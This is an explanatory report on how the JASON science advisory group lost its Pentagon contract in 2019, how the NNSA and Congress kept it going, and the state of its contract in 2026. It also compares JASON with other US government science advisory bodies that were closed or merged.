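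Even the release left confusion. The Nation's *The Secrets of the So-Called "Havana Syndrome"* noted that about 80 percent of the 98 pages remained unreadable and argued that the visible text did not support headlines about crickets and microwaves. This was partly right, because some headlines treated an analysis of sounds as an explanation of the illness, but the visible text did name crickets as the most likely source of the recorded noise. It is also unclear whether the government used the report. A State Department spokesperson told BuzzFeed that the report had helped the investigation, while a senior administration official said it had not informed the government's response.

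JASON wrote a second report on the incidents in October 2021. The Federation's copy came by way of the New York Times.

### Candor against accountability

The Agriculture Department's argument about frank exchange is the main case for letting sponsors own reports. Suppose an official suspects that one of the agency's favorite projects will not work. If JASON's answer stays private, the official can ask a blunt question and quietly end the project. If the answer will be public, an unfavorable report helps rivals and members of Congress who want to cut the budget. The official may then ask an easier question, choose a friendlier panel, or commission no report at all, which does less good than a private report that stops a bad project.

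Congress pays for these projects and often can't tell when an agency has ignored advice against them. In May 2019 a group of senators and representatives wrote that Congress had "long counted on" JASON's advice, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But Congress can't use advice it doesn't see. Agencies can also publish the reports that suit them and withhold the others, which would make the public record more favorable to their programs than JASON's findings are.

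Candor is a good reason to keep advice private when an agency has chosen to ask for it and hasn't yet acted on it. That reason hardly applies to the 2026 plutonium study, because Congress required the NNSA to request it. Publication might still make laboratory scientists more guarded when they next brief JASON, but the NNSA could have removed their remarks and published the rest. The candor argument also weakens with time. If an agency knew its unclassified reports would be published after, say, two years, it could still use the advice in private first, and Congress would eventually learn what JASON had said.

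### Which safeguards have worked?

Congress has ordered studies that the agencies might never have requested, including several of JASON's most important nuclear reports, but its orders have been less effective at making the results public. A similar dispute in 2026 concerned the Energy Department's internal review of its pit plans. Congress instructed the NNSA to give it a copy, but Nuclear Watch New Mexico still had to sue in July to try to get one for the public, Liang reports.

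Unclassified summaries have probably done more for public debate. Lewis posted the summary of the 2009 study on extending warheads' lives about two months after its date, while officials were still arguing about replacements. But a summary leaves out most of the evidence, so outsiders could not settle the laboratory directors' objections to the 2009 findings. The sponsor also controls whether a summary is released, even when JASON has written it for the public.

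Information requests work slowly and unpredictably. Martin Pfeiffer, a doctoral student in New Mexico, asked the NNSA in July 2019 for every unclassified report JASON had written for it since the start of 2017. In April 2024 the public page for the request (Pfeiffer 2019, *JASON reports*) still showed only acknowledgments. The 2026 requesters had the summary within weeks of receiving the blank version, but they already knew the study existed and had lawyers, and members of Congress wanted it too.

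In 1984 the researcher Peter Hayes found a citation to the 1967 report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam in a Pentagon database and requested a copy. The Nautilus Institute's *FOIA Discovery & How Nautilus Got the Story* recounts that the Pentagon sent a form reply and then nothing for years. The institute renewed the request in 1988 and 1999. The Energy Department finished its review in 2001, but the Pentagon then held the report for another check under rules introduced after the September 11 attacks. In July 2002 the institute appealed, with a statement from Freeman Dyson, who had helped write the report, that nothing in it justified keeping it secret. The report arrived that December, 18 years after Hayes first requested it.

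## Why did the Pentagon end the contract in 2019?

The Pentagon said it ended the contract because its Research and Engineering office needed one JASON study rather than several. No public document or on-record statement by anyone involved in the decision establishes another motive. But while the official reason can explain why the office would order fewer studies, it doesn't explain why Michael Griffin, the under secretary who ran the office, refused to sign a one-month extension that would have given another agency time to take over.

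### From competition to cancellation

In the autumn of 2018 the Pentagon was preparing to keep JASON going. An official told Aftergood that the Pentagon began a competition in November for a new five-year umbrella contract structured essentially like the old one. MITRE bid in January 2019. The Pentagon promised a reply by March 16 but did not send one, according to the Reuters investigation reprinted in the newspaper Prothom Alo.

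On March 28, three days before the old contract ran out, contracting officer Sharon Hilton replied to MITRE that the Pentagon was canceling the competition for a new one (Hilton, 2019, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*). She wrote that the Research and Engineering office now needed "only one study", so a new umbrella contract did not make economic sense. The remaining study was on electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio. Hilton expected it to take place in the Washington area rather than in La Jolla.

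She also wrote that the government would neither extend nor replace the program management task order, which paid for running JASON as a whole. The order for the electronic warfare study would include only the management that study needed. She added that the government did not mean to cancel JASON's spring meeting, but she understood that the decision would affect the meeting's agenda and purpose.

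The umbrella contract expired on March 31, and the management task order ran until April 30. MITRE said in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* that it was ending its support for JASON, as the letter had instructed. Hilton had not said this so directly, but she had withdrawn funding for everything except one study.

The public learned of this on April 9, at a House hearing on the nuclear weapons budget, and *Science* broke the story the same day. Representative Jim Cooper, the Tennessee Democrat chairing the hearing, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the NNSA, whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" JASON's contract. According to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2020 Priorities for Atomic Energy Defense* (2020), she answered that the Pentagon was "doing something with their contract." Cooper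 asked whether that was a euphemism for termination. Twelve days after the letter, Gordon-Hagerty still did not know exactly what had happened. She said that she had not looked into it but had asked her staff to, because the NNSA, one of JASON's main customers, had studies under way with the group.

### Ended, but not "terminated"

When Defense One asked about the cancellation, Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb replied that the Research and Engineering office "has not terminated its contract with the MITRE Corporation for JASON studies." This was literally true, because the umbrella contract had run its full five years and the management task order was still active. Babb then explained that the office would have no contract with MITRE for JASON after April 30. The Pentagon could end the arrangement by letting it expire, without terminating any contract.

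When the umbrella contract expired, every other agency that used JASON also lost access to it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* lists three studies the NNSA was planning, on the cyber security of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions, and plutonium aging. Physics World reported that the National Science Foundation had approached JASON about its research security study only that March.

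The electronic warfare study could not have sustained JASON for other agencies. A person familiar with the program told Defense One that JASON was built to produce 10 to 15 studies a year and could not run on one. Hilton enclosed an amendment, which needed MITRE's agreement, to extend the period for placing orders under the old contract. The extension might in principle have helped other agencies too, but it would have been of little use to them without the management task order. It is unclear what became of the amendment, since both Babb and Aftergood's official described the contract as expired.

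### Changed needs and economy

Babb gave the fullest official explanation to the trade publication Defense News. She wrote that the office's requirements had changed, and that the Pentagon remained committed to independent technical advice but wanted full value from every taxpayer dollar. Hilton had given the same reason in March, before anyone outside had complained, so the Pentagon did not invent it to answer its critics. But neither Hilton nor Babb said why an office that in November had expected to need several studies needed only one by the end of March.

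On May 3, a group of senators and representatives from both parties wrote to the acting defense secretary to ask why the contract had been cancelled and to request evidence that single contracts would save money and produce better work (Foster et al., 2019). Their letter also offers a clue about the study that survived, because they asked whether two independent assessments required by Congress, one on plutonium aging and one on electronic warfare, would still arrive on time.

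The second of these is presumably the study that Hilton offered MITRE. If so, the Research and Engineering office kept the one study that the law required and dropped everything it might have ordered by choice. That is consistent with "changed requirements", but it would mean the office had stopped wanting JASON's advice, not just that it needed somewhat less of it.

The savings were small. JASON cost about $7 million a year according to POGO, or about $8 million according to Reuters. The Pentagon, with a budget of about $700 billion, spent $7 million every six minutes. Ellen Williams of JASON told Reuters that other agencies paid for their own studies. If so, the Pentagon would save less than either figure. It was also asking for $104 billion for research and engineering, $9 billion more than the year before.

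The Research and Engineering office may have been paying for overhead that benefited everyone, since it held the management task order. The overhead may have been roughly $3 million, the amount Congress authorized for JASON's overhead in the fiscal year 2021 defense bill, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It is not clear who bore that cost in 2019. If the office bore all of it, dropping JASON would have saved about 0.003 percent of the research and engineering request, which hardly explains the urgency.

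Press reports quoted in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded* (2019) gave a slightly different reason, that JASON's open-ended nature no longer made sense to the Pentagon. This reason is also a little hard to believe if the aim was to save money, since an umbrella contract commits little or no money in advance.

The refusal to extend the contract is the biggest problem for the economic explanation. By the middle of April, Gordon-Hagerty had decided that the NNSA would take JASON on if the Pentagon did not want it, but she had only two weeks to arrange a new contract. She asked Griffin's office to extend the existing one by a month. The extension needed only Griffin's signature and would have cost his office nothing, because JASON already had enough money for the month. Levinson reports that Griffin refused. When Reuters asked Babb about this, she said she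 had nothing more to provide.

### An office head with no use for JASON

Most of the evidence suggests that the decision came from Griffin's office. According to POGO, *Science* reported that people believed the office was the driving force. Hilton based the cancellation on that office's needs alone.

Griffin's office was also unwilling to discuss the matter. As the deadline approached, MITRE officials and Jasons asked the office for a meeting. A secretary told them to fill in an online form, and the office then turned the request down. On April 8, according to emails reviewed by Reuters, Williams asked the office to continue the program, pointing out that this would cost the Defense Department nothing, and requested a conversation with Griffin as soon as possible. Three days later the office turned her down too.

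The simplest explanation is that Griffin did not want JASON's studies and saw no reason to administer them for other people. This accounts for the single study, the silence in March and the rejected meetings. It explains the refusal to sign the extension less well, because an official who merely had no use for JASON could have signed the form and been rid of the group by the end of May. Perhaps the office did not want responsibility, even for a month, for a program it had decided to leave, or perhaps Griffin wanted the program to end. Williams thought he did, and told Reuters that "they effectively tried to kill the program."

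Griffin declined to comment. The account of the refusal comes from an NNSA official and people connected with JASON, all of whom wanted the program to continue. Their account is good evidence of what Griffin did, particularly since the Pentagon did not deny it when asked, but it offers very little evidence of his reasons.

### Was the advice unwelcome?

The most specific theory about Griffin's motive concerns space-based missile defense. Griffin had played a central part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space, and still strongly favored them. On March 12, 2019, about two weeks before Hilton's letter, the Pentagon created the Space Development Agency and put it under Griffin. JASON had long been skeptical of space-based missile defense and, according to people who knew its schedule, planned a related study that summer. Laura Grego of the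 Union of Concerned Scientists told Reuters that Griffin was frustrated by what he saw as silly objections to such defenses.

All the evidence for this theory is circumstantial, though it fits the timing well and would explain why Griffin's office changed its mind between November and March. Grego was describing Griffin's views on missile defense and did not claim to know why the contract ended. Reuters did not report which agency had ordered the space study or whether Griffin knew about it.

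The old JASON studies that Reuters cites do little to explain the cancellation either. In 2008 JASON reviewed a proposal to use high-frequency gravitational waves, possibly in space-based sensors, and called part of the supporting research "simply and grossly the wrong calculation." The criticism was harsh, but the client was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and nobody has connected the study with Griffin. A 2010 study that found weaknesses in the Missile Defense Agency's testing is closer to Griffin's interests, but it was nine years old by the time of the cancellation.

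Aftergood gave NPR a more general explanation, that JASON offered "the opposite of cheerleading" and the Pentagon might have decided that it no longer wanted to pay for that. JASON's reputation makes this plausible, and some resentment of the group is long-standing. Steve Lukasik, who ran DARPA in the 1970s, called the Jasons "peaceniks" in a 2015 interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Independent Science Research Group, the Jasons, Is Set to Disband* (2019). But Aftergood was an outsider too, and Physics World presented his view as speculation.

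JASON's leaders did not make the accusation. Russell Hemley, the chair that spring, told POGO that the group had enjoyed "remarkable stability" under every administration and would not attribute the cancellation to hostility to science. Hemley was looking for a new sponsor and had reason to be tactful, so his comments are weak evidence that the decision was innocent. Still, nobody in 2019 described a demand or named a report that had given offense, whereas in 2002, when DARPA dropped JASON, members could describe the demand they had refused.

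### The wider cuts

The decision also came while the Trump administration was closing other advisory bodies. Aftergood thought it was part of a broader trend toward limiting independent advice. Cooper's question to Gordon-Hagerty also referred to the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which the government was ending too. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to cut a third of their advisory committees by the end of September, with the goal of reducing the total from about 1,000 to no more than 350.

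Officials defended the cuts as a way to save money and reduce red tape. Lisa Hershman, the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, told Reuters that formal boards were only one source of expert advice and that some outlived their mission. Robert Gates had already closed several boards as defense secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama. Bill Bowes, a retired vice admiral and former vice-chair of the Navy's committee, recalled that Gates decided the boards might not be worth the effort.

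This trend may have made it easier to drop JASON, but it is weak evidence for why the contract ended. Trump's order came more than two months after Hilton's letter and probably did not cover JASON, which was not a formal advisory committee. No one has produced an instruction to end the contract from the White House or anyone else above Griffin. The administration was also divided, as Gordon-Hagerty, who like Griffin was a Trump appointee, was trying to save the group after Griffin's office dropped it.

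### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for ending the contract, though its spokeswoman said little to support it. In a 2019 opinion column, Jill Aitoro, the editor of Defense News, argued that an outside group of scientists had been a novelty in the 1960s but was one of many by 2019. The Pentagon could turn to the National Academies, RAND, MITRE's research centers, DARPA and other innovation offices, the research arms of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and newer companies such as SpaceX and Palantir. Aitoro conceded that some of these had commercial interests but thought that together they could match JASON's brainpower. She added that JASON could still bid for individual jobs and that, if it disbanded, its scientists would find other ways to help.

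Others doubted that JASON had been as useful as its admirers claimed. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, told Defense News that cutting off access to expertise was a problem, but she also wanted to know who had commissioned JASON's studies, whether policymakers could understand them, and whether they had been useful. A former intelligence official had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality." This official saw no sinister motive in the cancellation. One study is a small sample, but JASON could not easily rebut the criticism, because it does not track what happens to its reports and most of them are secret.

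Agencies had requested 15 studies for that summer, and the Research and Engineering office wanted one, so it is fair to ask why that office should administer a contract that mainly served other agencies. Williams called the official rationale "ridiculous" because the other agencies paid for their own studies, but that is only a partial answer. If the NNSA and the intelligence agencies valued JASON enough to pay for it, one of them could hold the contract.

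Aitoro's list of alternatives is less convincing. Boeing and Lockheed Martin sell weapons to the Pentagon, and DARPA would often be judging its own projects. Hemley, by contrast, described JASON to POGO as "completely independent" of the military services and defense contractors. The suggestion that JASON could bid for individual jobs also depended on JASON surviving, but its members had no company of their own, and the Pentagon was ending the management order that paid for their meetings and administration.

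JASON's customers wanted to keep it. Gordon-Hagerty told Cooper that she could not speak to the group's whole history, but that its expertise was sound and she had found two recent studies, including one on tritium, thorough. Later in April the NNSA warned that a gap in the contract could harm its own and other agencies' critical national security studies. Nickolas Roth, a nuclear policy researcher at Harvard, told Gizmodo that losing JASON would be "profoundly misguided."

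The way the Pentagon left is much harder to defend than the decision to leave. If the Research and Engineering office had told the other sponsors in November that it no longer wanted to hold the contract, they would have had almost five months to find a replacement. Instead they had about one month, and some of them seem to have learned of the problem from the news. Hemley said he had no idea the cancellation was coming. The spring meeting was still on, but in late April Williams warned in *Science* that JASON might effectively disband soon afterward and would be unlikely to recover, even though senior officials across the government had indicated they wanted a one-year extension.

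## How was JASON saved, and how secure has it been since?

The NNSA saved JASON in 2019 by signing a short-term contract of its own with MITRE. Congress then directed the Pentagon to take the group back, which it did in early 2021. JASON has had plenty of work since, but it still depends on a contract that needs renewing every few years, and the law behind that contract provides no money. The ordering period of the 2021 contract was due to end on August 27, 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a successor.

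### The NNSA contract

On April 25, 2019, five days before JASON's management order ran out, the NNSA gave notice that it would hire MITRE to run the group through January 2020. It saved a good deal of time by not inviting other bids, since the Pentagon's abandoned competition had lasted more than four months. Gregory Wolf, an NNSA spokesman, told Defense News that the agency "cannot afford a contractual gap" in MITRE's services. The NNSA was planning three studies with JASON, including the one on plutonium aging, and JASON could not do them without a manager.

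The NNSA planned to do "market research" on how to get JASON's services in the long term, and a spokesperson told ExchangeMonitor that the agency had not ruled out dropping the group after January (Leone, 2019, *NNSA to Keep JASON on Life Support Through January*).

The agency signed the contract on June 6, just before the summer session. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019), it was worth $5 million over eight months and paid for the three studies and the group's management. The Pentagon's management order had ended about five weeks earlier, and JASON's remaining money could last roughly that long.

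In April the NNSA had planned an indefinite-delivery contract like the Pentagon's, but JASON's other customers could not use the first contract it signed, in June.

Some of the other agencies evidently found a way to get studies from JASON. The Federation of American Scientists' list of JASON's work for 2019 includes a study of biological threats for the Energy Department and a study of research security for the National Science Foundation. In the autumn of 2020, while the NNSA was still JASON's host, the group finished reports for two civilian agencies. One was for the Census Bureau, on making more use of confidential business data, and the other was for the National Science Foundation, on protecting astronomy from large fleets of satellites.

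The Federation of American Scientists described both reports that December but did not explain how the agencies had paid for them. The money may have gone through the Energy Department.

### Congress steps in

The members of Congress who wrote to the acting defense secretary on May 3, 2019 asked for "a permanent solution" for JASON. They were flexible about where it should go, suggesting the Research and Engineering office, the NNSA, or the Pentagon's Acquisition and Sustainment office, which buys and maintains weapons. The Federation of American Scientists saw no point in forcing JASON on the Research and Engineering office if that office had no interest in its work.

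Congress also tried to give JASON more work. Defense Daily's *House Panel's NNSA Funding Bill Tees Up More Work for JASON* reports that a House subcommittee's spending bill directed the NNSA to order at least one new study. Such orders help, but each pays for only one study and does not reopen JASON to other agencies.

The more lasting remedy was section 222 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, the annual law that sets defense policy. The House had proposed that the Pentagon's Acquisition and Sustainment office seek a contract to support JASON, while the Senate bill had nothing similar. According to U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790*, the Senate accepted the proposal with changes to the wording. President Trump signed the act on December 20, 2019 (White House, 2019), less than nine months after an official in his administration had let JASON's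 contract lapse. The act covered the whole defense program, so his signature is not evidence that he had a view on JASON.

### What section 222 requires

Congress directed the Pentagon to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis" on science, technology and national security, including ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats". The Pentagon could hardly meet an ongoing duty with one study on electronic warfare, which is all it had offered in March. But the instruction does not specify how many studies the Pentagon must order or how much it must spend.

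The negotiators expected one agreement covering many studies and open to other agencies, as earlier JASON contracts had been. This would restore exactly what the Pentagon had dropped. However, they stated this expectation in their report on the bill, and such reports guide officials but generally do not bind them as a statute does. Their explanation of section 222 mentions no budget, end date or penalty. It also leaves out who chooses JASON's members and who publishes its findings, so it protects JASON's access to work more than its independence.

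An authorization act permits spending, but Congress provides the money in separate appropriations. This distinction soon mattered for JASON, because the Pentagon requested nothing for the group in fiscal year 2021. The House added an authorization of $3 million for JASON's overhead to that year's act, and the final version kept it. Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons. The Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021, by 81 votes to 13, according to LegiScan's *US HB6395*.

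The Federation contrasted the missing request with what it called a clear directive from Congress. Timing may explain the omission, because the Pentagon sent that budget to Congress in February 2020, less than two months after section 222 became law, and had probably settled most of it earlier. Either way, Congress had to take up JASON again within a year to get its overhead into the budget.

The 2020 act also ordered two specific studies, one on electronic warfare and one on the W87-1, a planned warhead for a new land-based missile. It required the NNSA to hire JASON for the W87-1 study, which had to include the risks to the warhead's certification. JASON would therefore review one of the NNSA's main projects while depending on the NNSA's contract to keep operating.

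### The return to the Pentagon

The Pentagon took 14 months to replace the umbrella contract. On January 9, 2020, the NNSA gave notice that it would extend its own contract for up to a year while the Pentagon worked on a new one, Defense Daily reported. Robert Levinson of Bloomberg Government valued that month's extension at up to $10.4 million, about twice as much as the original deal. In February the NNSA said it would give JASON more work by the end of April, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA to Contract for More JASON Work by April* (2020).

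In late November 2020 the Pentagon confirmed that it would open a competition the following month. Only nonprofits and federally funded research centers could bid, and the winner would need clearance to handle top secret material. MITRE was the only bidder. Its new contract began on February 28, 2021.

Michael Griffin, who had refused to extend the old contract, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who had rescued JASON, had both left office by December 2020. Griffin's departure may have made the Pentagon's return easier. The law still seems to have shaped the result, since the new contract had the structure the negotiators had asked for and went to the office the House had named.

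JASON was soon working for a range of agencies again. In January 2022 it issued reports on microelectronics that can withstand radiation and on privacy protection in the 2020 census, both in the Federation of American Scientists' collection. The contract's description also lists studies of space systems, unconventional sensors and plutonium aging, so the NNSA could get its plutonium advice through the Pentagon's contract and no longer had to host JASON.

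### Which office holds the contract?

JASON's sponsor under the 2021 contract was probably the Acquisition and Sustainment office, although the records conflict. HigherGov lists the contract as an award by the Research and Engineering office, which would mean that JASON had returned to the office that dropped it. But the same page reproduces the Pentagon's announcement, which says the contract supports Acquisition and Sustainment. When section 222 passed, the Federation had expected JASON to move to that office.

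The conflict probably comes from an old office code. The contract record lists the funding office as "OUSD(AT & L)", the former office for acquisition, technology and logistics. In 2018 the Pentagon split that office into one for Research and Engineering and one for Acquisition and Sustainment, and HigherGov seems to have matched the code to the wrong successor. A 2026 order has the same code and label, so it is not good evidence that JASON has moved back.

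A third office, Washington Headquarters Services, signs the contract and posts the notices, but it is not the office seeking JASON's advice.

### The contract in 2026

By 2026 JASON had nearly reached the ceiling on its contract. The $7.0 million order for a year of management, which began on March 1, brought total orders to about $52.3 million, more than $5 million above the original ceiling. That excess is very likely why the Pentagon announced on March 10 that it had to raise the ceiling, though the public notice on GovContractFinder does not give the new figure.

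The period in which agencies could place orders was due to end on March 31, but the Pentagon extended it by almost five months, to August 27. In 2019, Griffin's office had refused to extend the previous umbrella contract by a month. The contrast suggests that in 2026 the Pentagon wanted JASON to continue, or at least did not mind.

On May 21 the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage JASON under the next contract. It issued a "sources sought" notice, listed on HigherGov, which the government uses to identify interested organizations without committing to buy anything. Replies were due on June 4, 12 weeks before the ordering period ended. That was tight but possible, since in 2020 the Pentagon took about three months to go from confirming a competition to starting a contract.

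What happened after August 27 does not appear to be public. The Pentagon may have extended the contract again or signed a new one without much notice, or it may have let the ordering period end. JASON's supporters in Congress complained loudly within weeks of the 2019 cancellation, so the lack of similar protest is mild evidence that nothing so drastic has happened.

Even if the Pentagon has let the ordering period end, JASON should not face the same emergency as in 2019. Agencies could not place new orders under the umbrella contract, but existing orders could continue, and the management order runs to February 28, 2027, if the Pentagon keeps paying for it. By about July, the Pentagon had committed only $1.6 million of the $7.0 million, according to HigherGov. JASON normally settles its questions with sponsors in the spring, so a gap in the umbrella contract would become serious when agencies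 tried to order studies for summer 2027.

### Who pays for JASON now?

According to funding records, the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, replaced the Pentagon as JASON's main funder in fiscal year 2019. The actual change in customers was probably smaller, because the earlier records seem to list other agencies' money as the Pentagon's.

From June 2019 until early 2021, however, the agency whose warheads JASON reviewed also decided whether JASON had a contract. The public evidence does not prove that this affected JASON's findings. The 2021 contract separated the two roles again, at least for nuclear weapons work.

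It is harder to say who has paid since then. Of the roughly $46.0 million the government had committed under the 2021 contract, HigherGov traces only about $108,000 to a budget account, the Pentagon's research account. That is too little to show who paid for the studies.

### Customers, Congress or the law?

JASON survived 2019 mainly because one customer, the NNSA, had money and an urgent need. Section 222 became law almost eight months after the Pentagon's management order ended. If the NNSA had waited for Congress, JASON would have missed its summer session and might well have disbanded. But Congress was partly responsible for the NNSA's interest, because a Senate committee had asked for the work on plutonium aging.

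The NNSA alone would probably not have restored the old JASON. It bought studies for itself, kept its commitments short and would not say whether it wanted the group in the long run. Other customers valued JASON, but none publicly offered to take over the umbrella contract, and each had good reason to hope that someone else would run it. Congress solved that problem by assigning the contract to the Pentagon, and then had to add overhead money that the Pentagon had not requested.

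The law therefore helps mostly when members of Congress are paying attention. It gives JASON's supporters something to cite, which they lacked in 2019, and an official who wanted to drop the group again would have to reconcile that with an instruction to use it "on an ongoing basis". But an official could keep a contract and order very few studies, and JASON could shrink a great deal before anyone could show that the Pentagon had broken the law.

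## How have other government science advisers been closed or absorbed?

Other science advisory groups have lost government support in much the same way as JASON. President Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, and Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Navy announced the end of its research advisory committee one day after the Pentagon told MITRE that it was dropping JASON. The Pentagon dismissed the members of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board in 2021, ordered the boards' members removed again in 2025, and merged the two boards in 2026. The President's Science Advisory Committee is the only case with good evidence that the advice itself was the cause.

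### The President's Science Advisory Committee

President Eisenhower created the committee within weeks of Sputnik by promoting a languishing group from the Office of Defense Mobilization, according to a paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Its 18 scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington two days a month, and several hundred others sat on its panels. In *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix written in the 1970s, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel explained that the president needed a check on agencies that recommended their own projects.

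In 1969 Nixon asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. Former members and consultants of the President's Science Advisory Committee testified against it one after another, and a senator said he could not find any former presidential science adviser who favored deploying such a system. People connected with the committee had also opposed the government's supersonic airliner. They said they were speaking as private citizens.

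The committee learned of its dismissal in the fall of 1972, at a meeting on how to improve its relations with the president. Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, recalls arriving late and running into the physicist Luis Alvarez, who told him, "We've been fired." Guyford Stever directed the National Science Foundation and would soon take over much of the committee's work.

The public learned of the changes on January 26, 1973, when President Nixon sent Congress *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), which is reprinted in the U.S. Code. The plan abolished the Office of Science and Technology, which supplied staff to the President's Science Advisory Committee, and moved the office's duties to Guyford Stever's National Science Foundation. Congress had 60 days to object and did not. The plan does not mention the committee, presumably because an earlier president had created it without a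 law, so Nixon could dismiss it without Congress's permission.

Nixon said he wanted to streamline the White House. Closing the science office and a space council would save a little over $2 million a year. William Baker, the president of Bell Laboratories, told reporters that the science office had done its job so well that agencies could now coordinate their own research, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* (1973). Nixon also told Congress that he would rely mainly on the Pentagon for advice about military technology, even though the Pentagon was one of the agencies the committee was supposed to check.

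Stever thinks blaming missile defense alone is too simple. Under Eisenhower, the science advisers were almost the only people in the White House working on national security. President Kennedy then enlarged the staff of the National Security Council, which took over that work, and the scientists moved on to subjects such as car emissions, where clear answers were harder to find. President Johnson's White House began to lose confidence in them during the Vietnam War.

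All this helps explain why Nixon could do without the committee, but it explains less of the hostility toward it. When Stever said the government still needed something similar, two of Nixon's senior officials replied that it would not happen, and Stever remembers that the White House could not bear even the committee's name. Without the opposition to Safeguard, the committee would probably have lost influence but not been expelled.

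One former member told Physics Today that the new arrangement might work better for civilian research, because Stever would report through George Shultz, the treasury secretary, who had real power over the economy. But Congress repealed the transfer in May 1976, and later presidents had their own science committees.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because its members were tired of relying on the executive branch's experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who complained during the debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned." A board of six senators and six representatives supervised the office, which produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in a little over two decades.

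The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lost its funding in 1995, when a new Republican majority was trying to shrink the government. House and Senate negotiators settled the matter on July 27, Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Critics complained that the office was too slow for the pace of legislation and that some of its reports were biased, but the main argument was that it duplicated work done elsewhere. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the office's duties. Similar doubts had come up before the office opened.

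Supporters suspected that Congress closed the office as a gesture. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, said his colleagues were in a "scorch and burn" mood, in testimony that AIP quoted at the time. The Foundation for American Innovation says the main motive was to give the new majority the moral authority to cut more deeply elsewhere. It also credits an office study of the Social Security Administration's computers with saving $368 million. A useful office can still be easy for Congress to cut, particularly if Congress wants to show that it is cutting its own budget first.

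No single finding seems to have caused the office to close. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so lawmakers could revive it by appropriating money and reappointing its board and outside advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act did not include the money.

The critics were partly right that someone else could do the work. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, began producing technology assessments at Congress's direction in 2002, and in 2019 it planned to expand its science staff from 49 analysts to 140. But by then it had published only 16 assessments, fewer than one a year.

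### The Naval Research Advisory Committee

A 1946 law established the Naval Research Advisory Committee and the Office of Naval Research. According to *Naval Research Advisory Committee*, an online encyclopedia article, the secretary of the Navy appointed up to 15 members for two-year terms. The law did not protect the committee once the Navy started reorganizing. To reduce the number of advisory committees, officials made it a subcommittee of the Secretary of the Navy Advisory Panel, which dealt with policy. A Navy official told FAS (2019) that this arrangement was a poor fit for technologists, and that the committee closed when the secretary decided to close the panel.

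Thomas Modly, the under secretary of the Navy, ordered both closed on February 21, 2019. The Department of Defense's public notice, *Termination of the Secretary of the Navy Advisory Panel* (2019), appeared on March 29 and took effect three days later. It contained no explanation, and the Navy did not return calls asking for one. The same Navy official could not think of anything the committee had done to cause offense.

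The next year, an interim report that may have offended the Navy came to light. The committee had written it in November 2018 about the Naval Research Laboratory, which helped pioneer GPS. *Navy Lab's Future Is At Risk, Report Warns* (Aftergood, 2020) published the findings after the Navy refused to release the report. The committee found that most of the laboratory's buildings were in terrible condition, with leaks and failing heating and air conditioning. It also found that neither the laboratory nor the Navy as a whole had a strategic plan for science, and that the Navy's leaders had little direct contact with the laboratory's scientists.

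Aftergood concluded that the Navy had "eliminated the messenger." Modly's order came only about three months after the report, so the suspicion is reasonable. But the Navy agreed about the buildings and requested money to repair them, and the laboratory said it had been carrying out many of the committee's suggestions, including the one for a strategic plan. Modly also closed the parent panel, which had not written the report. Without an internal document that mentions the report, the earlier reorganization is at least as good an explanation.

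### The Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board

The Pentagon founded the Defense Science Board in 1956. By the early 1970s it had 24 members, mainly from defense-related industries. The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, brought in business leaders such as Michael Bloomberg and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. It persuaded the Pentagon to adopt large-scale cloud computing and a set of ethical principles for military AI.

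Both boards were caught in a dispute between the Trump and Biden administrations. After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary, removed dozens of members from Pentagon boards and appointed replacements, including Trump's former campaign manager Corey Lewandowski. Within days of taking office, President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a review of 42 advisory panels and dismissed the members of 31. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) quoted a senior defense official who said that Miller's late appointments had driven the decision. In the Department of Defense's official memo, *DoD Advisory Committees* (2021), Austin wrote only of stewardship and of matching the panels to the Pentagon's priorities.

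Pete Hegseth, Trump's next defense secretary, did much the same in April 2025. He removed the members of boards that neither the president nor Congress appointed, because he wanted "fresh thinking" (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*). The deputy secretary could keep members who were needed for national security work.

On January 29, 2026, Hegseth approved merging the two boards into the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the merger as the end of an era of overlapping groups that delayed results for soldiers. Nothing either board said seems to have provoked it. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) noted that the Pentagon's AI strategy that month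 left out the Innovation Board's ethical principles, but that shows a change in AI policy rather than a reason to merge the boards.

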